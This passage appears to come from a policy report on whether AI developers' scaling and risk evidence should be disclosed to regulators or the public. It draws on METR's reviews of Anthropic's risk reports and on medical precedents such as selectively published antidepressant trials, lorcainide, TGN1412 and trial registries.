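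The public sentence accurately stated the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two, so a public reader could reasonably have pictured 1.3 or 1.5. The spread of METR's own results shows that no method in this field can tell 1.97 from 2.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not carry out the assessment, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it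 expected from future models.

In this case, private evidence changed a conclusion that could affect a company's obligations under its own policy. The correction took sixteen weeks, from 15 July to METR's publication on 5 November. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic's models would have made as much progress in that time as they previously made in about seven months. A regulator who received the private version in August could have asked about the 1.97 figure immediately.

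METR's reviewers specialise in measuring AI progress, and they could compare the text with interviews and raw data. An official with only the document might have accepted the central estimate without looking further. The case also doesn't show how often public and private versions differ, because it involves one document from a company that invited the reviewers in and allowed them to publish the discrepancy.

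The same report contained some information about models Anthropic had not released. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points to an internal system called Model 2, which scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. He suggests several possible reasons why Anthropic held Model 2 back, including that it was specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release.

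### The February report and its survey

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion in its May review but wrote that the report did not adequately support it.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one when it summarised the results. METR also objected that the argument considered only full automation of research, when a large speed-up short of that could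 also be dangerous.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It changed its view because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This evidence existed because people outside Anthropic could use the model. When a model stays inside the company, reviewers lack such evidence and must rely much more on the developer's own documents.

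The February report also shows why counting redactions is a poor measure of what a company withholds. It contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted METR's comments, but METR pointed out that it relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had left out, such as the results of internal research tests. METR did not review whether leaving this out was appropriate. In a separate March review of a report on the risk that the same model would commit sabotage, METR (2026) saw the full unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria. A rule that limited only redactions would therefore not cover evidence that a developer summarises in a sentence or leaves out from the start.

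### The terms on which reviewers come in

All these reviews were by invitation, and their terms affected what the public could learn. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the fullest account of such terms, for a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies received a draft a week before publication but could not veto the report. METR considered this arrangement an improvement on earlier ones.

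Any company could also leave the pilot, without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some supporting details were removed without any note, so readers cannot tell how much the companies cut. The right to leave unannounced could also have distorted the sample, because the published report would have looked the same if a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and left.

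METR acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and many small decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. After the Anthropic assessment, it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

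The need for an invitation probably also affects which companies outsiders know about. A developer that expects a bad review can decline to host one, so firms that have opened their records may differ from the rest. The bias could also run the other way, since Anthropic let METR in and the review produced an uncomfortable finding. Outsiders have learned a lot about Anthropic from these reviews but little about its rivals.

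### Google DeepMind and the unreleased models

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

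Weeks later the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. The News International reported, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, that he had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if the acceleration began in the autumn, or if Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely, but outsiders don't have the data to decide.

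The contrast with Anthropic is just as hard to interpret. The companies may have had different experiences, or their indices may measure different things. Google DeepMind reported its own finding, while METR was an outside reviewer with access to the records. A regulator with both sets of figures could apply one method to both and see whether the difference remained, which readers of the public statements cannot do.

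In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The report relied on insiders, whose fears are not measurements, but the companies' own data confirm that such models exist. Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had published the company's loss for models since GPT-3.5, including one unreleased model, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

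Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. The curve included three internal models from August, September and November, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Unreleased models are not always so far ahead. By dprkay's estimate, two of the internal models in METR's chart were only about three weeks of progress ahead of public models of the same date.

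These publications give a small example of what outsiders do with scaling evidence once they have it. Within two days of OpenAI's release, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to the figures, leaving out the unreleased model. It found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. But OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so some of the change might reflect a greater emphasis on code in training. The paper also listed further data that would help to interpret the trend.

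The figures also showed that loss can be misleading when a company discloses nothing else. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their losses were almost identical, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning, which hardly changes the loss, and is about what Anthropic's models gained in a year and a half at their earlier pace. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of the three, at about 0.876, but scored only 137. An official who received only loss curves would have ranked it as the most capable of the four.

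McCandlish added the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases far less. Anthropic had known these figures, but many outsiders had got them wrong, and estimating compute from the models' abilities would have given too high a number.

### Do developers report their results selectively?

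A discrepancy in one risk report does not show a pattern. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when results are published or withheld depending on what they show. Without a full list of AI companies' experiments, the closest thing to a study of this bias is about a public leaderboard.

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several private versions of a model there before release and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

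Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so part of any gain would have been real, but a reader who sees only one score cannot correct for the selection.

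The leaderboard's operators rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that their policy on testing before release was public and that a company does not treat another unfairly by submitting more models. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. Neither the operators' reply nor this affiliation removes the statistical problem. But the study covers scores that companies want to be high, and it provides no direct evidence about dangerous capabilities.

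Companies have mixed incentives when they report danger tests. A low score helps a company avoid costly precautions, but one that wants to impress investors or persuade legislators may be happy to publish a high score. AI companies have issued many alarming statements about their own models. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the unpublished results are all worse than the published ones, and cannot correct for them with a single adjustment.

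Even published scaling results often lack the details readers need to check them. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling trends and found that most left out information needed to reproduce the work. Such omissions need not be deliberate, but they matter because small choices in fitting a curve can change the forecast. A developer could also file a document with as little detail as many of these papers and still claim to have disclosed its results.

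Companies have also become less open overall, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what developers disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of the criteria and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the same firms disclosed that much less. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and outsiders cannot place a model on a scaling curve without it.

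A low transparency score shows that information is missing, but not whether companies withheld it because of what it showed. Singh and colleagues could learn more about Meta because its variants had competed on an outside platform, where other people could count them. Outsiders can't count most scaling experiments, because developers run them on their own machines.

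## Unpublished drug trials: what studies of publication bias found

Medical researchers can count unpublished studies because companies have to tell an outside body about a drug trial before it starts. An ethics board must approve any experiment on people. In the United States, a company must also register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. The ethics boards' and FDA's records therefore include studies whatever their results. To measure publication bias, researchers search the journals for each recorded study and check whether studies with favourable results were published more often than those with unfavourable ones.

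Statisticians can also test for missing studies using only the published results. Small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect, for example, so a shortage of those with poor results suggests that some are missing. But Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, warned that no such test can reliably detect bias or rule it out. The tests can also disagree. In *Cardioprotective effects of puerarin against myocardial ischemia–reperfusion injury*, a review of animal experiments on a plant compound, one test indicated bias for three outcomes, while a method that estimates the number of missing studies found none.

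### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 placebo-controlled trials and 12,564 patients. For each trial, the sponsor had told the FDA in advance how it would collect and analyse the data and which result would be the primary outcome, the main measure of success. It then had to report the results by that method and submit the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalysed. A sponsor therefore could not drop a trial with poor results from this record or switch to a more favourable outcome.

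The researchers then looked for a journal article on each trial. They searched databases and reference lists, and wrote to the companies about any trial for which they found no article. When they found an article, they treated the first comparison of drug and placebo in its results as its main finding, since few articles named a primary outcome.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
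|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Most of the "questionable" trials had missed their primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones, or had unclear results. The published articles presented 48 of 51 trials (94 per cent) as successes, whereas the FDA had counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51 per cent). In the 11 trials that were published as positive against the FDA's judgement, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the primary outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a better one.

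Turner and colleagues also measured how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They used effect size, the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size for all the drugs together was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32 per cent higher. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, that would raise the apparent benefit from about 2.5 points to 3.3. Every drug still beat placebo when the researchers combined all its trials.

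Unpublished trials explain only part of the exaggeration. The published trials had an average effect of 0.37 by the FDA's figures, so leaving out the others added about 0.06 to the true figure. Flattering accounts of the published trials added about another 0.04. Requiring every trial to be published would have left some of the distortion in place. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report is more like a flattering account of a published trial than an unpublished trial, because it left out how close its central estimate was to the threshold.

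Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit their negative trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials, so some trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in those articles. The uncertainty about journals matters less for AI, because developers usually publish test results on their own websites, where no journal can reject them.

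### Newer drugs and other kinds of trial

A follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), applied the same method to 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013 and found that reporting had improved. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. They reported seven of the other 15 (47 per cent) in agreement with the FDA, compared with 11 per cent of such trials for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, an overstatement of about a fifth, compared with a third for the older drugs.

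The remaining bias was concentrated in two of the four drugs. Five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, and the sixth tested desvenlafaxine. Two other negative trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in a joint article. Its headline result was positive, but depended on a different way of handling patients who dropped out. Every trial of the two drugs approved in 2013 was published in agreement with the FDA. With so few drugs, one or two companies' habits could account for much of the change. Turner and colleagues thought that new rules on registering trials and reporting their results had played a major part, but accepted that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway.

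Antidepressants are an extreme case. Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?*, a 2024 review by an organisation that compiles medical evidence, combined 204 reports covering 165,135 trials, of which only 53 per cent had appeared in a journal. Across the 19 reports that compared results, the odds of publication were 2.69 times as high for positive trials as for negative or inconclusive ones (95 per cent confidence interval 2.02 to 3.60). At that ratio, if half of the negative or inconclusive trials were published, about 73 per cent of the positive ones would be. For the older antidepressants, the odds ratio is about 58, counting any kind of publication.

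The average bias in medicine is therefore substantial but far smaller than Turner's first study might suggest. A low publication rate is weak evidence of concealment, because many trials with good results are never published either. But commercial funding seems to matter, since trials with other funders had about twice the odds of publication in Cochrane's review.

Unfavourable results also took longer to come out, an average of 2.6 years compared with 2 years for positive ones. A drug may stay on sale for decades, so late evidence still has some use. A forecast of the next AI model's abilities would be useless after two years, except for checking how well the developer forecasts.

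### Nine deaths on lorcainide

Most of this research concerns how well drugs work, while the worry about AI developers is that they might withhold evidence of danger. There are signs of the same problem with harms. Turner and colleagues had earlier found that journal articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious adverse events incompletely, and in ways inconsistent with the FDA's information. They would also have missed any evidence of harm from a drug that a company abandoned, because they studied only drugs the FDA had approved.

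Doctors hoped that lorcainide would suppress dangerous heart rhythms after a heart attack, and in 1980 a British team tested it in a small trial. Nine patients died on lorcainide and one on placebo. The researchers put the difference down to chance, and the drug's development stopped for commercial reasons. Their results came out only in 1993, when *The effect of lorcainide on arrhythmias and survival* (Cowley, Skene and colleagues) presented the trial as an example of publication bias.

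Chance could have produced this result. If the drug had been harmless and the two groups equal in size, nine or more of the ten deaths would have fallen in the lorcainide group about 1 per cent of the time (11 chances in 1,024). A team that had not set out to measure survival could reasonably have wanted more evidence before blaming the drug. But other doctors who were giving similar drugs to large numbers of patients could not take the result into account. In 1989 a large American trial showed that two of those drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased the risk of death.

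Earlier publication might have prompted such a trial years sooner, but it might also have changed less than one would expect from the death count. By the late 1980s, reviews of published trials already indicated that drugs of this type were probably lethal, yet doctors kept prescribing them. For publication to change practice, someone also had to combine the small trials and persuade the people who could act on them.

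AI developers could easily repeat the lorcainide team's mistake. Suppose three companies each see an unexpected jump in hacking scores in one small model. Each may attribute it to chance or a faulty test. A regulator with all three results would have a much better reason to investigate. Publication would let outsiders make the same comparison, but the regulator would need only confidential disclosure.

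### TGN1412 and the advice to share early results

In another case, the warning would have had to come from laboratory work and the earliest trials in people. TGN1412 was a monoclonal antibody, an engineered protein that binds to one target in the body, and it stimulated immune cells. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man Studies* (2007) gives the fullest account of its trial. On the morning of 13 March 2006, staff at a London research unit dosed eight healthy volunteers at ten-minute intervals, six with the antibody and two with a placebo. Symptoms began within one to two hours, and by midnight all six who had received the antibody needed intensive care.

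They had suffered a cytokine storm, a massive release of the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) reported that monkeys had received 500 times the dose without suffering one. The government appointed an expert group, which concluded that the antibody had acted on its intended target. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports the group's explanation that a drug specific to one species has weaker effects in others, so animal tests may not reveal what it does to people.

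The drug's developer, TeGenero, had acknowledged the possibility. In a response to the ethics committee on TeGenero's notepaper, an immunologist wrote that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but could not be completely excluded. The British regulator approved the trial, and its medical assessor did not question the short intervals between doses or the plans for dealing with a cytokine storm. Confidential disclosure of this drug's file therefore did not prevent the harm. The Royal Statistical Society criticised the developer's summary of its laboratory and animal work for reporting numerical results mostly in words and giving little overview of the experiments. An AI regulator could just as easily receive an accurate warning in a form that gives its staff no reason to act.

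The Expert Scientific Group on Phase One Clinical Trials (2006) made 22 recommendations in its final report. According to PharmaTimes, it called for more cautious dosing and independent expert advice, and it wanted regulators to collect information from unpublished preclinical studies (laboratory and animal work) faster. European and international regulators could then share signals of risk through a database that would be confidential at first. The group suggested similar sharing of safety results from phase 1 trials, the first small trials in people.

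Drug companies had already tried sharing such results voluntarily. From 1991 to 1998, a trade association of European research units collected its members' reports of serious adverse events in confidence. The reports covered 128 events in 65,205 participations, about 1 in 500. The association disbanded in 2003, and its successor did not continue the exchange. Until May 2004, Britain had no national database of these events and did not require units to report them from phase 1 trials. After the TGN1412 disaster, experts reassured the public that first trials in people were very safe, but they were relying mainly on the record of chemical drugs and had little evidence about antibodies.

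The British regulator told PharmaTimes that it had already put the group's recommendations on approving trials into practice and was discussing others with European regulators. The government promised an expert panel to review high-risk applications. Scientists at the NIBSC, Britain's standards laboratory for biological medicines, identified new laboratory tests that may better predict a cytokine storm, and developers now use them.

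Data sharing moved more slowly. In March 2007, three months after the final report, the Royal Statistical Society was still calling for a database of phase 1 harms. It wanted the database to be open to people outside the regulator and to include volunteers who had no reaction, since nobody can calculate a rate of harm without them. The European Union's older trial database holds phase 1 trials, but those conducted only on adults are generally not public, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register. Trials approved under a 2014 regulation are publicly accessible through a newer system. That regulation covers drug trials generally, so the change cannot be credited to the expert group alone.

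### Who had the data

The FDA knew that only 38 of the 74 antidepressant trials had succeeded, and it approved the drugs on that basis. Doctors, patients and other researchers were the ones misled. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team had to use paper copies of the FDA's reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews of the four newer drugs were on the FDA's website, but a doctor would have had to know to look there.

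Turner's results therefore support publication more directly than confidential disclosure. Doctors faced a distorted literature even though the regulator had the data, so a stronger duty to inform the regulator would not have helped them. Companies have also sometimes withheld data from the FDA, but that is a separate problem. The TGN1412 recommendations better support confidential disclosure, because the expert group wanted regulators to compare results from different companies before anyone decided what to make public. However, those recommendations were expert advice given after a disaster, and they do not measure how much such sharing achieves.

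Still, confidential disclosure made Turner's research possible. The FDA's files contained the complete list of trials, with their primary outcomes fixed in advance, and outsiders could check the journals against them years later. Turner and colleagues worked from the FDA's written reviews, not the companies' raw data. An AI regulator could likewise publish its own assessment of a developer's forecasts while withholding the training methods behind them.

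Whether the public needs such an assessment depends on who has to make decisions. Government officials deciding whether to hold back a model can use a confidential file. A hospital deciding how urgently to repair its software, or a legislature deciding whether the law is adequate, has only what is published, like the doctors who had only the journals. But publication is riskier for AI, because some scaling evidence could help a criminal or a foreign army, while a negative antidepressant trial is of little use to them.

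### How far the comparison holds

Scaling evidence is used to predict what a future system will do, whereas a late-stage drug trial estimates what a drug does now in people like those who will take it. Scaling evidence is therefore more like the work done before the TGN1412 trial, when researchers measured an effect in cells and monkeys and used it to work out a dose for humans. Such measurements can be accurate and still lead to a wrong prediction.

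The Royal Statistical Society proposed that researchers rate their confidence that such work measures what it is meant to measure and, separately, their confidence that the result carries over to people. The lower rating becomes the overall rating. By the same method, an AI developer's loss forecast as accurate as Marin's would rate high on measurement, but the overall rating would be low if the developer used the forecast to predict hacking skill.

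The statisticians also objected to treating the absence of a visible effect as proof of safety. A standard rule of thumb is that if none of n subjects reacts, the true reaction rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If none of 20 animals reacts, for example, the true rate could be up to 15 per cent. In the same way, a small AI model that fails all of 100 hacking exercises could have a true success rate of up to 3 per cent on exercises of that kind. That limit applies only to the small model, and a larger one may do much better.

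The size of the bias in medicine does not carry over to AI either. The 32 per cent figure describes an average benefit across 12 drugs, and scaling evidence has no comparable average. Drug trials are also large, separate projects with written plans, whereas a developer may start many small training runs and abandon some because of a software fault. A researcher who found that a company had published 1 per cent of its runs would learn very little until someone decided which runs counted as studies. The motive to report selectively does carry over, although AI companies' incentives are more mixed.

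The Royal Statistical Society wanted early-phase drug researchers to publish regular updates on how they predict human effects from laboratory and animal results, and on how precise those predictions are. It saw no public interest in keeping the performance of safety experiments secret. This suggests that AI developers could publish the equivalent, their records of past forecasts, with relatively little commercial harm. A regulator would need those records anyway, and they would not reveal how a company trains its models.

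## Trial registries: what changed when studies had to be registered

Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of them. A trial registry is a similar list that is open to the public. Researchers enter a study before they know its results, so anyone can later check whether the results were published and whether they concern the outcome the researchers first chose. Sponsors now register nearly every trial that they hope to publish in a leading journal or use to win approval for a drug. They are much less reliable about posting the results, because the FDA rarely enforces the law that requires it.

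### How registration became compulsory

In 1986 John Simes, an Australian cancer researcher, proposed an international registry of trials. He had compared published trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer with trials registered in a cancer database when they began. In the published trials, combinations of drugs prolonged survival significantly more than single drugs, but the registered trials showed no significant difference. Simes could not make anyone register, but campaigners took up his argument. *Registering transparency*, a history of the World Health Organization's registry platform, recounts that they spent the next two decades presenting the lack of transparency in drug research mainly as a problem of bias.

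The first US law on trial registration was intended mainly to help patients find trials they could join. According to *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), the FDA Modernization Act of 1997 created ClinicalTrials.gov and required sponsors to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The registry opened in 2000 but did not accept results until 2008.

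A lawsuit then drew attention to bias in June 2004, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud over the use of its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in children. CBS News' *NY State Sues Drug Giant* reported his accusation that the company had suppressed four unfavourable studies. The medical journal JABFM described a leaked company memo about a 1998 trial in which the drug had not helped adolescents. The memo's writers advised the company to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit the commercial damage.

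GlaxoSmithKline settled within three months. It paid $2.5 million and became the first major drug maker to agree to disclose all its studies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ (2004) reported that the company had to run an online registry for ten years and post results within ten months of a drug's first sale. The law firm Reed Smith (2005) pointed out that GlaxoSmithKline had already given its regulator, the FDA, the results of all its paediatric trials, so the dispute concerned what doctors and patients knew.

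Medical journals acted next, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in September 2004 that its members would refuse to publish unregistered trials. Eysenbach (2004) wrote in *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research* that from July 2005 one participating journal would consider only trials registered before they started. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register, according to *The ICMJE and URM*, and the registry had to belong to a non-profit body and be free for anyone to search. Only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified at the time. Registrations there rose substantially, and rose further after the next US law, according to *Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias* (2022).

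That law, the FDA Amendments Act, followed another drug scandal. In May 2007, two Cleveland Clinic researchers reported that GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone was associated with more heart attacks. Their data came partly from the registry that the paroxetine settlement had created. Congress passed the Act that September. It required sponsors to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal published them.

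Sponsors and researchers disagreed for years about which trials the Act covered. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) describes how this confusion also prevented outsiders from measuring compliance. The US health department settled most of the questions in a rule published in 2016 that took effect in January 2017. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018, more than ten years after the Act. The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

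### What an entry contains

An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov must give:

- the purpose and design of the study
- where it takes place, who may take part and whether it is still recruiting
- the primary outcome and any secondary outcomes.

Under the 2016 rule, a sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025). A summary of the results is due within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. The journals require registration earlier, before anyone enrols.

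Most of the half a million studies on the registry are there voluntarily. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) lists the kinds that US law exempts, including observational studies, studies of behaviour and phase 1 drug trials. Phase 1 trials most resemble AI scaling experiments, because they are small, early studies that researchers use to plan larger ones. American lawmakers therefore exempted the stage that a registry of scaling evidence would most need to cover. Sponsors can also obtain a certificate to delay reporting results for a product the FDA has not yet approved.

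### Fewer favourable results after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards.

Registration could produce such a drop by stopping researchers from choosing their primary outcome after seeing the data. A trial of a useless drug that measures ten unrelated outcomes has about a 22 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one, by the usual statistical standard. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make one of those measures the primary outcome,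 the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

The comparison can't prove that registration was the cause, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledged. All of the later trials registered before publication and none of the earlier ones did, so any other change around 2000 could explain the figures equally well. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out one rival explanation, that later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos had hardly changed.

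Their list of trials gives another reason for doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials had start dates before 2000, when the registry opened. Those teams must have registered partway through, and some had probably chosen their main outcome years earlier in an unpublished plan. To isolate the effect of registration, researchers would need similar trials from the same years, some registered and some not, ideally assigned at random. Comparing registered with unregistered trials from one period is easier, but careful teams may be more likely both to register and to run a sound trial.

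The 2007 law allows another before-and-after comparison, which bears more directly on publication bias. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined trials behind the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had registered 64 per cent of the trials that predated the law's requirements and posted results for 10 per cent. They registered and posted results for all the trials that the law covered. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 were never published in a journal and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. All 6 such trials under the law were published in a journal, 1 of them with a misleading interpretation.

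Six trials is a small sample. If the old rate of 17 in 29 had still applied, a record that good would have occurred by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The improvement also fits the one Turner and colleagues found for newer antidepressants, and it has the same rival explanations, including lawsuits such as Spitzer's.

### Outcomes that changed after registration

Registering an outcome helps only if somebody compares it with the published one. In *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 323 trials. Only 147 had been adequately registered, with a clear primary outcome entered before the trial ended. In 46 of these (31 per cent), the published outcome differed from the registered one. They could determine which result the change favoured in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant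 one.

Ten years later, nearly all trials were registered, but researchers were still switching outcomes. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) examined 559 published trials and found only 4 with no entry at all, compared with 89 of Mathieu's 323. Among the 389 with a clear outcome registered in advance, 130 (33 per cent) had changed it. The two samples cover different fields, so the small rise means little, but there is no sign of a fall. Rates vary by speciality. A November 2026 review, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, cites a study in which 18 per cent of cancer trials had switched.

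In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether journals would correct the record. They checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in 2015, found 58 with at least one undeclared discrepancy, and wrote to the journal about each. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although both had endorsed the reporting standard the trials had breached.

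The figure of 58 in 67 sounds worse than those from the other studies because it includes secondary outcomes and new outcomes that researchers added without declaring them, on average more than five per trial. The trials reported 76 per cent of primary outcomes correctly. Changing an outcome is legitimate if the researchers declare the change, and Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct.

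Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. The checks required registry entries and published plans, so registration made the switching visible even where it did not prevent it. For AI, this means a regulator would have to budget for staff to compare plans with results, since neither developers nor the readers of their reports can be relied on to do it.

### Late results and missing fines

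DeVito and colleagues found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 1,722 of them (41 per cent) within the one-year limit and for 2,686 (64 per cent) in total, including late postings. The share posted on time had stopped rising in July 2018. The researchers estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, and they found no record that it had imposed any.

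Reporting has improved a little since. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. About 70 per cent therefore had results, compared with 64 per cent in 2019, though the FDA and DeVito's team may have selected trials differently. By the end of March the agency had sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. A spokesperson told RAPS, in *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*, that the aim was voluntary compliance and that penalties might follow.

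So far the FDA has used its formal powers sparingly. It had sent 232 preliminary notices from 2013 to April 2026, and eight formal notices from 2021 to April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. A July 2026 copy of the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list shows no fine against any of the eight recipients. In response to an earlier petition, the agency had agreed to publish its preliminary notices but declined to commit to fines, Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that Duchesnay and Addex received noncompliance letters in October.

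Europe has a similar problem. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that fines under the EU's 2014 regulation are rare. Private sponsors of French trials completed in 2021 had made 69 per cent of their results available within three years, compared with 21 per cent for public bodies.

In the United States too, companies did better than universities, with about three times the odds of reporting on time after DeVito and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Sponsors with many registered trials also did far better than those with few. A registry of advanced AI would mainly cover a few large companies, so 41 per cent is probably too pessimistic a guide. However, when a trial missed its deadline, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company ran it than if a university did. Universities may often be late because they are disorganised,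 while some companies may have decided not to report.

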